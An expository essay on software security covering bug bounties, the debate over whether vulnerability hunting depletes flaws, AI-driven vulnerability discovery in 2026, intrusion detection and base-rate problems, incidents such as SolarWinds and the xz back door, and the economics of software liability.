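Netscape started the first well-known bug bounty programme in October 1995, offering cash for serious security flaws in a test version of its browser. Few companies copied it until Google began paying for Chrome flaws in 2010, at $500 to $1,337 each. HackerOne, founded in 2012, runs programmes for other organisations, so a company no longer has to recruit its own researchers. Microsoft had no programme until 2013, when it offered up to $100,000 for new ways around its exploit mitigations. Apple started an invitation-only programme in 2016 and opened it to everyone in 2019.

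Rewards have risen a long way since then, but exploit brokers still advertise more:

| Target | Developer's top payment | Broker's top offer (Crowdfense, 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, with no action by the user | $2 million, or over $5 million with bonuses (Apple, 2025) | $7 million |
| Chrome, full exploit chain | $250,000 (Google, 2024) | $3 million |

Developers don't have to match brokers' prices. A broker wants a reliable, finished exploit, demands secrecy and often pays in instalments that stop if someone fixes the flaw. A researcher who reports the flaw to the developer can take credit publicly and doesn't have to wonder which government will use the work. But the gap for Chrome is twelvefold, and some people will sell to whoever pays most.

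Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, compared bounties with hiring staff. Over three years, Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox. Each programme cost roughly as much as employing one full-time security engineer over the same period. In Chrome's released versions, outsiders earned 371 bounties, while Google's most productive employee found 263 flaws. In Firefox's, outsiders earned 148 and Mozilla's most productive employee found 48. These figures suggest that bounties are good value, but they exclude the cost of the employees who sorted the reports. The study covers only two famous browsers, which attract more volunteers than an obscure product would.

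Part of the advantage comes from having many different people look. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) studied 35 programmes on HackerOne and found that each researcher tends to run out of new flaws in a product fairly quickly, because the next one is harder to find. Someone with different skills can start with flaws that are easy for them. Researchers also move to newly launched programmes, where nobody has yet collected the easy rewards. A company therefore gets more from attracting new researchers than from keeping existing ones. A drop in reports also doesn't prove that its product is nearly free of flaws, since researchers may have moved on.

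### The depletion dispute

Eric Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, questioned whether searching for flaws helped. He used a public database of 1,675 flaws and followed four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. If searching depletes the flaws in a given version of a program, reports should become rarer as it ages. Rescorla found no clear decline, though he couldn't rule out a slow one.

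His argument also depends on rediscovery. Publishing a flaw does some harm, because attackers use it against people who haven't installed the fix. Leaving it alone does harm only if attackers find it themselves. Let *p* be the chance that they do, *S* the harm from their secret use of it, and *D* the harm that follows disclosure. Ignoring the cost of the search, finding the flaw is worthwhile only if

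*p* × *S* > *D*.

If secret use does three times as much harm as disclosure, *p* has to be above one third. If flaws are so plentiful that attackers and defenders rarely find the same ones, *p* is tiny and the defenders are wasting their time or making things worse.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter (2006) answered the first part in *Milk or Wine*. They traced 140 flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its careful code reviews, through 15 releases over seven and a half years, and found that 62% were already there in the first release they studied. Reports of these old flaws became significantly rarer over time, but the decline was slow, and the flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. The study improved on Rescorla's data by tracing each flaw back to the release that introduced it. However, it had no good measure of how hard people were searching, and OpenBSD's developers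 searched harder than most.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, draws on data that outsiders rarely see, covering 207 exploits that a private research group held between 2002 and 2016. The flaws behind them stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years after the group found them. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a given stockpile, other people found and published about 5.7% of the flaws within a year. The group may have kept flaws that were unusually hard to find. RAND could also count only public rediscoveries, so it would have missed a foreign intelligence service that found the same flaw and kept it secret.

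In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used records of more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and phones, to estimate that 15% to 20% had a second discoverer within a year. A steady rate of 5.7% a year gives a 25% chance of rediscovery over five years, while 15% to 20% a year gives 56% to 67%. Under Rescorla's inequality, with the threshold at one third, the search does net harm at the lower rate but is clearly worthwhile at the higher ones.

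### What AI found in 2026

All of these studies measured human searchers, who are scarce. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025 (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). On April 7, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave technology companies and open-source developers access to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview so they could search important software for flaws before attackers had similar tools.

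Outsiders can follow only the open-source part, which Anthropic lists on a public dashboard. The May figures below for reports and patches come from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
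| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The most prominent criticism is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counted 217 fixes, 15 of them since September. It could attribute only 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers had used two of them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked these claims and found that the 217 covers only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while developers had patched 629. The 0.5% also excludes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found in their own products with Mythos.

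VulnCheck has a stronger case about accuracy. Anthropic's reported 94.2% validity rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had reviewed, about a sixth of the total. Anthropic also counted duplicates as valid, along with bugs that maintainers declined to fix, so a valid finding may be a real bug that maintainers would not recognise as a vulnerability.

Glasswing was a small part of a much larger increase in published flaws. Recorded Future's *AI Hype vs. Reality* reports about 21,000 in 2021 and nearly 50,000 in 2025. In July 2026, forecasters expected roughly 66,000 for the year, far above their original estimate (APNIC, *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch*, 2026). Hendrix and Faler note that the count passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025.

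Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting, which the forecasters also pointed to, rather than from AI or more discovery. Greig notes that a handful of vendors, including the router company Totolink, accounted for many of the year's disclosures. Since 2024, the Linux kernel's maintainers have given catalogue numbers to almost any fix that might affect security.

Google's September analysis tried to separate the flaws that AI had probably found from the rest. Half of the flaws in the AI group let an attacker run code on the target remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 58% of the AI group medium-risk and 39% low-risk, against 28% and 69% of the others, according to Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*. That leaves about 3% of each group in any higher category, so the AI group differed mostly in having more medium-risk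 flaws and fewer low-risk ones. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point their agents at important systems. It also warns that public records undercount AI's discoveries.

Attackers have used few of these flaws so far. VulnCheck found known attacks on 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws in the first half of the year, or 1.3%, which is about the rate for all flaws (Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). This counts against the idea that AI mostly finds harmless oddities, and also against the most alarming predictions.

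Rescorla's worry that disclosing flaws helps attackers is still partly justified. An AI agent found the BeyondTrust flaw, and attackers began exploiting it within days of the announcement. Nobody knows whether they would have found it on their own.

### When reports became cheap

Bounties worked partly because writing a convincing report took skill and time. Language models made it easy to write one before they became good at finding flaws. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer tool built into billions of devices. The bounty he ran from 2019 paid about $100,000 for 87 genuine flaws. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from over 15% to under 5% in 2025, as people submitted plausible text that a chatbot had invented. If each report takes two hours to check, that drop raises the work per genuine flaw from about 13 hours to about 40. Stenberg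 ended the payments in January 2026.

Curl had also benefited from AI. In autumn 2025, its developers fixed about 50 bugs from a list that one researcher had compiled with AI tools and checked. But better models didn't remove the need for checking. In May 2026, Mythos produced five "confirmed" flaws in curl, and after hours of review the developers accepted only one, which they rated as low severity. VulnCheck says that in a later batch of 34 reports from Anthropic, the developers rejected 19, rated six as low severity and had nine left to assess. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, which saves work but lets attackers see the flaws before they are fixed.

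Other programmes closed because there were too many real flaws to fix. HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which rewarded people for finding flaws in widely shared open-source software, stopped taking reports in March 2026, saying that flaws were being found faster than they could be fixed. Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, then suspended its own rewards because the programme had funded them. Companies with large security teams are in a different position. For example, Hale (2026) reports in *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* that OpenAI was raising its rewards in November.

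Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step" in its own reporting of flaws. In October, it opened a scanning service that open-source projects can join, and sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had agreed to receive them. This gets warnings out sooner but leaves the checking to maintainers, who have the least time for it. KIberblick runs a much smaller search, with 120 findings in 15 projects, and verifies each finding before reporting it. It says developers have fixed 80% of them. The figure is self-reported and covers hand-picked projects, but careful checking probably explains much of the difference from Glasswing's 12%.

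Finifter and colleagues could ignore the cost of triage in 2013 without changing their conclusion much. A similar study today would have to make it a main consideration, because the payment may be the smallest cost of a bounty.

### Does 2026 settle the dispute?

The number of flaws now being found supports Rescorla in one respect, because it shows that decades of human searching had left far more flaws than most people supposed, even in the software that Ozment and Schechter studied. Carlini and colleagues reported in April that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Reviewers had missed it through most of the period that the 2006 study covered and for another two decades. The decline that Ozment and Schechter measured was probably real, but only for the flaws that people could find at the time.

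A record number of discoveries is also what the start of depletion would look like. Suppose programmers add 1,000 flaws a year to a system, and searchers find 10% of the existing stock each year. The stock settles at 10,000, with 1,000 finds a year. Then AI raises the annual share to 50%:

| Year after the change | Flaws at the start | Found that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
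| 3 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Eventually | 2,000 | 1,000 |

In this invented example, the number of flaws found each year jumps fivefold to 5,000, then falls back to its starting level when only a fifth of the flaws are left. If the supply were practically endless, the count would stay near 5,000. One year of high counts can't distinguish the two cases, so the counts for 2027 and 2028 will be more informative.

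Researchers at Cisco's Talos unit expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. The best-known sign of this comes from Linux, where Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) reports that fixes in BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small checked programs, were outpacing new bug reports by early November. Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that the tide "*may*" be starting to turn, and that most other parts of the kernel hadn't reached that point. Some headlines overstated this, saying he saw signs that the flood had peaked. Fixing bugs faster than they arrive is good news because it shrinks the backlog of known bugs, but it doesn't show how many unknown ones remain.

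Overlap between independent searches is more direct evidence of the supply of flaws. If two teams each find 100 flaws in the same code and 50 are the same, the code probably contains about 200 that such teams can find (100 × 100 / 50). If only one is the same, it probably contains about 10,000. Unit 42 compared 14,090 AI findings in open-source software with public records and found only 85 matches, most published two to eight weeks after Unit 42 found them. That suggests a very large supply, but public records omit flaws that other teams have found but not yet published, so the true overlap must be higher.

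Glasswing's duplicates suggest that rediscovery is becoming more common. Anthropic's ledger listed two duplicates on September 8 and about 1,670 on November 2. The later count is 4% of all its findings, but 23% of the 7,349 whose details it had published by then. Some may be repeats of Anthropic's own findings, or come from catching up on old paperwork. If most are real rediscoveries, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within months is already well above RAND's 5.7% a year. By Rescorla's own reasoning, that makes finding flaws more worthwhile, since an attacker with a similar model would probably have found many of them anyway.

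Whether the flaws had run out would still depend on the searcher's ability. WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, suggests that AI could eventually find all the flaws it can in old software, after which only better models would find more. Each new model would then find another, smaller batch, and whoever had it first would have a temporary supply of zero-days. Developers could test this by running successive models on the same unchanged code, with the same budget, and counting the new flaws each one finds.

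## Detection, response and the attackers who still get through

Even if developers fixed every flaw they could find, attackers would still get in through stolen passwords, dishonest employees and flaws that only the attackers know about. Intrusion detection is the attempt to notice them once they are inside. James Anderson, who wrote the 1972 report on reference monitors, suggested in 1980 that computers could search their own logs for signs of misuse.

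Dorothy Denning turned this into a general design in her 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. She started from the same facts as Schell but drew a different conclusion. Existing systems had flaws that nobody could afford to find and fix, and their owners wouldn't replace them with secure ones that had fewer features. Even a perfectly secure system couldn't stop an employee from abusing legitimate access. But an intruder would probably behave differently from the person whose account they were using, and a computer could measure the difference.

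Anomaly detection raises an alarm when an account's behavior departs far from its usual pattern. Suppose an accountant opens 40 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10. A detector set to four standard deviations would raise an alarm if the account opened 81 files. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/4², or about 6%, of ordinary days can be that unusual, whatever the accountant's habits. Anomaly detection can catch attacks that nobody has seen before, but an intruder can change the account's behavior slowly enough that the new pattern counts as normal. The main alternative is to search for signatures, the traces that known attacks leave behind, which produces fewer false alarms but misses new attacks.

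For the next two decades, most companies concentrated on keeping intruders out of their networks and largely trusted whatever was inside. A break-in at Google did much to change this. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) disclosed that attackers in China had stolen some of the company's intellectual property and targeted at least twenty other large companies in finance, technology, chemicals and other industries. The attackers had used a zero-day in Internet Explorer, so prompt patching would not have kept them out. Over the following years, Google rebuilt its internal systems so that connecting from its offices gave a computer no special privileges.

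Debora Plunkett, who ran the part of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that protects secret government networks, stated the new doctrine in December 2010, when she said the agency had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in" (quoted by Fox News). Security staff now call this "assume breach", which means designing defenses as if some attackers were already inside. Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, thought this was not news to specialists, but that few companies worked that way.

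### What each layer sees and misses

Most detection depends on logs, the records computers keep of logins, file transfers and changed settings. Investigators can find only what someone chose to record and keep. Kutscher describes a back door called BRICKSTORM that stayed in networks for nearly 400 days. Companies commonly delete logs after 90 days, so the record of the break-in was gone by the time anyone noticed it. An intruder who controls a machine can also erase its logs, so careful companies copy them to a separate system.

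Endpoint detection software runs on each laptop and server. It records which programs start, which files they open and which addresses they contact, and it can disconnect a suspicious machine from the network. If a word processor suddenly opens a command line and downloads a program, the software can react even if the malware is new. But routers and the gateways that let staff connect from home usually can't run this software. Mandiant reports that some of the intruders it investigated in 2025 stayed unnoticed for a long time by hiding in such devices.

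A company segments its network by dividing it into zones and blocking most traffic between them. An intruder on a receptionist's laptop then has no direct route to the payroll server. But administrators need tools that reach every zone, and an intruder who takes over one of them can use the same routes.

Zero trust takes segmentation further by checking every request, wherever it comes from. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) advises designers to trust the company's own network no more than any other. When an employee tries to open the payroll database, a gateway holds the request while a "policy engine" checks who is asking, whether the device meets security requirements and whether the request fits that person's usual pattern. If the checks pass, the gateway connects the employee to that database and nothing else.

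This is much like a reference monitor for a whole company, except that nobody has proved it correct. Anyone who takes over the policy engine can approve their own requests. Rose and colleagues also acknowledge that an intruder with a human resources employee's laptop and credentials may still get into the personnel database, because that employee is allowed to use it. Zero trust is a set of principles that each organisation has to fit to its own systems. NIST, the US standards agency, later worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 example systems showing how to do this.

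When an alarm turns out to be real, responders try to work out everything the intruder has touched before they act. If they remove one back door and miss another, the intruder can return, this time knowing that defenders are looking. The work requires skilled people, who are scarce, and it increasingly has to be done quickly. In many criminal attacks, one group breaks in and hands its access to another, which does the damage. Kutscher reports that the median time to this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Responders therefore need to investigate even minor malware alerts promptly, including at night.

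Backups help a company recover when all of these defenses have failed. A company hit by ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them, can wipe its machines and restore the files from a copy, though this doesn't undo any theft of data. Ransomware gangs have responded by deleting backups and attacking the systems that manage them, so Kutscher recommends copies that nobody can alter, kept separate from the company's ordinary administrator accounts.

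### A thousand false alarms

Suppose one event in a million on a company's network is malicious, and a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. In a million events, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms and at most one true alarm. An analyst who spends five minutes on each will need about 83 hours to check them all.

In general, if *p* is the share of events that are malicious, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags, the chance that an alarm is real is

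*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *d*. Replacing a detector that catches half of all attacks with a perfect one reduces the false alarms per true alarm from 2,000 to 1,000. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% reduces them to 100.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson calculated what share of a detector's alarms would be real in a small office with a million log records and two intrusions a day. He assumed an intrusion affects about ten records, so two of every 100,000 groups of ten would be malicious. If a detector caught 70% of intrusions and wrongly flagged only one harmless group in 100,000, 58% of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even if it caught every intrusion. Studies of power stations and factories suggested to Axelsson that operators stop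 trusting an alarm when half its warnings are false. AI companies have the same problem when they search millions of accounts for a few dangerous users.

Defenders can improve the odds by combining signals. If two independent signals each go off for 0.1% of harmless events, both go off for only one in a million, which leaves about one false alarm for each real one. In practice the signals are rarely independent, because something like an administrator doing emergency repairs at 3 a.m. may set off several at once.

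The intruder also has to act many times. If each action has a 1% chance of leading to discovery, an intruder who takes 200 actions has an 87% chance of being discovered. This reverses Schell's point that the designer must find every hole while the enemy needs only one, because an intruder already inside has to avoid every alarm. But spies can limit themselves to very few actions, and an intruder who takes only 20 has an 18% chance of being discovered.

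### Dwell time

The best-known measure of detection is dwell time, the number of days an intruder is present before anyone notices. Since its report covering 2011, Mandiant has published the median dwell time for the intrusions it investigates.

| Year | Median dwell time (days) |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 |
| 2015 | 146 |
| 2020 | 24 |
| 2023 | 10 |
| 2024 | 11 |
| 2025 | 14 |

Part of this fall doesn't reflect better detection. Ransomware gangs have to reveal themselves to get paid, usually within days, while spies try to stay hidden. As ransomware became more common, it added many short stays to the sample. In 2020, when ransomware accounted for a quarter of Mandiant's investigations, the median was 5 days for ransomware and 45 for everything else. That explains much of the difference between 45 days and the overall figure of 24. Ransomware can't explain most of the earlier fall from 416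 days, but Mandiant's customers had also changed. Many of the early ones were victims of Chinese espionage, which tends to last a long time.

Organisations have become better at finding intruders themselves. They were the first to detect 52% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 43% the year before. Outsiders told the victim in another 34%, according to a news summary of Mandiant's report, and the attacker presumably did in most of the rest. But espionage intrusions still went undetected for a median of 122 days. This measure leaves out intrusions that nobody has found, which are likely to include the longest ones.

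### SolarWinds

The 2020 attack through SolarWinds got past nearly every practice described so far. SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and governments use to manage their networks. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) attributes the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service and dates its start to September 2019. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) describes how the malicious code behaved.

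1. The attackers broke into SolarWinds and planted a program on the computers that assembled Orion. It swapped in their code during assembly, so SolarWinds' programmers saw nothing odd in their own files.
2. SolarWinds signed the resulting updates and published them between March and May 2020. The digital signature correctly showed that they came from SolarWinds.
3. Up to 18,000 customers received the back door. Those who updated promptly got it soonest.
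4. The code did nothing for 12 to 14 days, which would outlast most tests of a new update. It then looked for security software, disabled some products and stayed quiet if it found certain others.
5. It contacted the attackers with messages disguised as Orion's normal usage reports.
6. In the networks they cared about, the attackers switched to stolen credentials and ordinary remote access. They connected from addresses in the victim's own country and removed their tools when they had finished.

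Segmentation was little help, because Orion was designed to reach machines all over the network. Endpoint detection also had a gap. Krebs on Security (2020) found a SolarWinds support page warning that the company's products might not work properly unless customers exempted the products' folders from antivirus scans.

The US Justice Department almost caught the attack in May 2020. According to Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (2023), it noticed a server with a trial copy of Orion communicating with an unfamiliar system, but didn't realise what this meant. The investigators sent SolarWinds the name of a file they suspected. beSpacific's *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever*, which quotes *Wired*'s investigation, reports that the company's engineers found no vulnerability and that the correspondence stopped after some weeks. The engineers were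 looking for a mistake in their code, but the attackers had planted the back door deliberately.

One of the victims, FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant, finally discovered the attack. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia*, told Congress that in November 2020 FireEye's staff looked into an alert that an employee had registered a second phone for login codes. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, so this was a small example of the base-rate problem, and most companies would probably have ignored it. FireEye asked the employee, who hadn't registered a new phone.

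More than 100 people then worked on the investigation. After running out of other leads, they took the Orion software apart and found the back door. According to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye's network*, the attackers had by then been in the network for several months but had been active for only a few hours at a time, sometimes with a week in between.

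The Washington Times (2021) reports that the attackers compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, was concerned that the government's multibillion-dollar defenses had missed them all. One of those defenses, a network of sensors called EINSTEIN, became useful only after FireEye had published what to look for, which is the usual limit of signature detection. Federal News Network's *How CISA limited the impact of the SolarWinds attack* recounts that EINSTEIN then helped confirm which agencies were victims.

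### xz

Whoever planted the xz back door gained control of the project without needing to break into anything. xz is a free compression tool whose code is part of nearly every Linux system, and for years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how someone using the name Jia Tan took over.

Jia Tan sent a harmless improvement in October 2021, then more. In spring 2022, people nobody had heard of began to complain that Collin was too slow and should hand the project to someone else. They were probably invented for the purpose. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby and that he had long-term mental health problems. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan was a co-maintainer who could change the code directly without anyone's approval, according to The Intercept (2024). In March 2023, Jia Tan arranged to receive the reports on xz from Google's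 free bug-finding service.

In February 2024, Jia Tan hid the back door in files that looked like damaged archives used for testing. The script that activated it was only in the packaged release, not in the public source code that a reviewer would read. The script ran only when someone built xz for certain kinds of Linux.

The real target was OpenSSH, the remote login software. OpenSSH doesn't use xz, but several Linux distributions had modified it in a way that also loaded xz's library. The back door replaced the function that checks a visitor's key, so the attacker could run any command without logging in. The split between OpenSSH's monitor and its unprivileged child did not stop the attack, because the library was already loaded in the privileged part. Exploit mitigations and memory-safe languages would not have helped much either, because Jia Tan didn't exploit a memory error and a maintainer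 can also hide a back door in Rust.

Andres Freund, a database engineer at Microsoft, found the xz back door by accident. He noticed that remote logins on a test machine were using a lot of processing power, and that a tool for finding memory errors was flagging problems in xz. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) wrote that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He said he was not a security researcher, but he kept looking until he found the cause, and published it on March 29. The back door had reached only test versions of a few distributions, but on March 28 Jia Tan had been asking Ubuntu to adopt it.

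It is hard to know how much of this was luck. Freund might easily have ignored a half-second delay. But the complexity needed to hide the back door also made it slow and caused the memory errors, and Jia Tan had already had to rush out a second version to suppress those errors. Another developer had also just removed the link between xz and the software that OpenSSH loaded, to reduce unnecessary dependencies. That change would have defeated the attack once distributions adopted it.

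### Telephone networks and telephones

Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, shows how much an attacker can do without a planted back door or even a zero-day. It broke into at least nine US telephone and internet companies and collected call records, some calls and texts, and information from the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In an August 2025 advisory, the US and its allies said that the group had succeeded with publicly known flaws, and that they had not seen it use any zero-days. The White House said that one administrator account at one company gave access to more than 100,000 routers. These were ordinary failures of patching, segmentation and least privilege, on equipment that endpoint software doesn't cover. According to Jen Easterly, who ran the US civilian cyber agency CISA, her staff had first seen the group on government networks, which helped investigators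 uncover the wider campaign.

Attackers can compromise a phone even when its owner does everything right. In June 2023, the Russian security company Kaspersky announced that spyware had infected its employees' iPhones through invisible messages that nobody had to open. The exploit chain used four zero-days and got through Apple's mitigations and sandbox on phones with every available update. The sandbox also helped hide the spyware, because it prevents security apps from inspecting the rest of the phone. Kaspersky found the spyware by noticing strange traffic on its office Wi-Fi and then examining the phones' backups. Most people have nobody monitoring their Wi-Fi for such signs. Many other cases came to light only because Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined the phones of journalists and activists.

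### Supply-chain attacks in 2025 and 2026

The SolarWinds attackers spent about six months preparing their first malicious update, and Jia Tan spent more than two years. More recent attackers have mostly stolen the credentials of developers who were already trusted, which takes much less work.

| Attack | What it got past | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| tj-actions, March 2025: attackers altered a tool that over 23,000 projects used to build software | Version labels, which the attackers moved to point to malicious code | A monitoring product saw builds contacting an unexpected address |
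| chalk, debug and other JavaScript packages, September 2025 | Two-factor login, because a fake support email tricked the maintainer | An automated scanner and failing builds, within hours |
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025: a worm that spread through hundreds of JavaScript packages | Publishing controls, using credentials stolen from each new victim | The worm posted stolen secrets in public |
| LiteLLM, March 2026: a library for connecting programs to AI models | Publishing controls, using credentials stolen through a compromised security scanner | A bug in the malware crashed a developer's computer |
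| axios, March 2026: a very widely used JavaScript library | Trust in the maintainer's account, which the attackers had taken over | Automated scanners, within minutes |

Defenders caught most of these within hours, compared with months for SolarWinds. That is partly because companies now scan new packages automatically, but the attackers were also easy to notice. They wanted to steal as many passwords or as much cryptocurrency as they could before someone stopped them.

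Companies can avoid many such attacks by waiting a few days before they install a new version, and some package managers now offer this as a setting. But attackers now often exploit newly disclosed flaws within days, so a company that delays every update for a week will be late with urgent fixes. Companies usually compromise by delaying routine updates and installing security fixes right away, but this fails if the attacker labels the malicious version a security fix.

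### Against a patient state

People responsible for sensitive networks have acknowledged that some attackers will get through, although vendors' advertisements sometimes promise to stop every breach. Plunkett said at a 2010 forum that "the most sophisticated adversaries are going to go unnoticed on our networks". Mike McConnell, a former director of the NSA, told the same forum that an inspection of major computer systems had found that adversaries had penetrated every one of any consequence. Rose and colleagues write that no enterprise can eliminate the risk. Mandia told Congress that organizations can't prevent every incident, and argued for finding intruders sooner and warning other victims faster.

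Mandia and McConnell had a commercial interest in this view, since Mandia's company investigates break-ins and McConnell was by then working for a defense contractor. Plunkett's remark is more persuasive because she was describing the limits of her own agency's work, on networks that had far more money and expertise behind them than a normal company's. James Mickens, then a researcher at Microsoft, made the same point as a joke in 2014, dividing attackers into Mossad (Israel's intelligence service) and everyone else. He said that good passwords and a little common sense were enough to handle everyone else, but that no defense would stop Mossad.

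The joke leaves out how detection limits even a very capable attacker. Russia's spies had a back door available in up to 18,000 organisations and are known to have gone further in about 110 of them, or 0.6%. They may not have been interested in most of the others, but each additional intrusion would also have given defenders another chance to detect them, for example by asking an employee about a second phone.

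## Who pays for insecure software: incentives, liability and secure-by-design rules

When Russian spies used SolarWinds software to break into government agencies and companies, the victims mostly had to pay for their own investigations and repairs. SolarWinds agreed to a $26 million settlement with shareholders whose stock had lost value, not with customers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission also sued the company over what it had told investors about its security, then dropped the case in November 2025. SolarWinds lost business too, but its customers bore much of the cost, even though they had no way to check how it built its updates.

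### Why insecurity can pay

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology does. One of his examples was cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless, and fraud eventually became widespread, while US banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. Four countries are a small sample, but it is plausible that banks have little reason to prevent fraud they don't pay for.

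An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. Anderson's example, taken from the economist Hal Varian, is a computer owner who might spend $100 to protect their own machine but wouldn't spend even $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon. In 2016, the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and routers, mostly by trying about 60 factory-set logins, and used them to knock websites offline. The cameras kept working, so their owners had little reason to complain to the manufacturers.

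Even buyers who want security have trouble recognising it. Suppose sellers have 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 "lemons" worth $1,000 each, and buyers can't tell them apart. Buyers will offer the average, $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car for that, so only lemons stay on the market and the price drops to $1,000. A company that spends an extra year securing its software has the same problem as the owner of a good car, because customers can't tell that its software is more secure.

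A certificate could help, but much depends on who pays the evaluator. The US government ran the Orange Book evaluations itself and relied on the results. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory, so the vendor can look for the one that asks the fewest questions. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) quotes Anderson and Moore as finding some schemes so badly managed that approved products were less secure than random ones.

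The market also rewards companies for shipping first. People choose an operating system partly because it runs the programs they want, and programmers write for the system with the most users, so an early lead tends to grow. Anderson thought it was therefore rational for Microsoft to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Strict access controls would have made work harder for the programmers Microsoft needed to attract. This helps explain why the market for A1 systems failed. Anderson didn't expect small, checkable security cores to arrive soon.

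Anderson also used a simple model to show how much testing defense takes. A product has a million bugs, and each takes a billion hours of testing to find, on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, so the chance that they include the attacker's bug is only 1%. (Anderson wrote 100,000 and 10%, but the lower figures follow from his own numbers.) The defender does much better if one change can remove a large share of the bugs, such as the compiler Anderson suggested to prevent stack overflows. Usually only the owner of a big platform can make such a change for everyone, so that owner's incentives matter a great deal.

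### Why customers rarely win in court

Software companies normally license their programs rather than sell them outright, and they typically promise very little in the license. Microsoft's Windows terms limit most claims to what the customer paid. Open-source licenses usually offer the code "as is", with no warranty.

US courts have mostly enforced these terms. In a leading case from 2000, the construction company Mortenson had submitted a bid $1.95 million too low because of a bug in its bidding software. The vendor, Timberline, already knew about the bug and had sent a newer version to some other customers. The Washington Supreme Court still upheld the license, which limited Mortenson's claim to the price of the software. The judges reasoned that businesses may agree on how to divide a risk, and that a vendor who had to cover every customer's losses would charge far more.

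In most US states, someone who has no contract with the manufacturer, such as the owner of a website that Mirai knocked offline, can't sue it for negligence over financial losses unless they also suffered an injury or property damage. The manufacturer can also argue that the attacker caused the harm.

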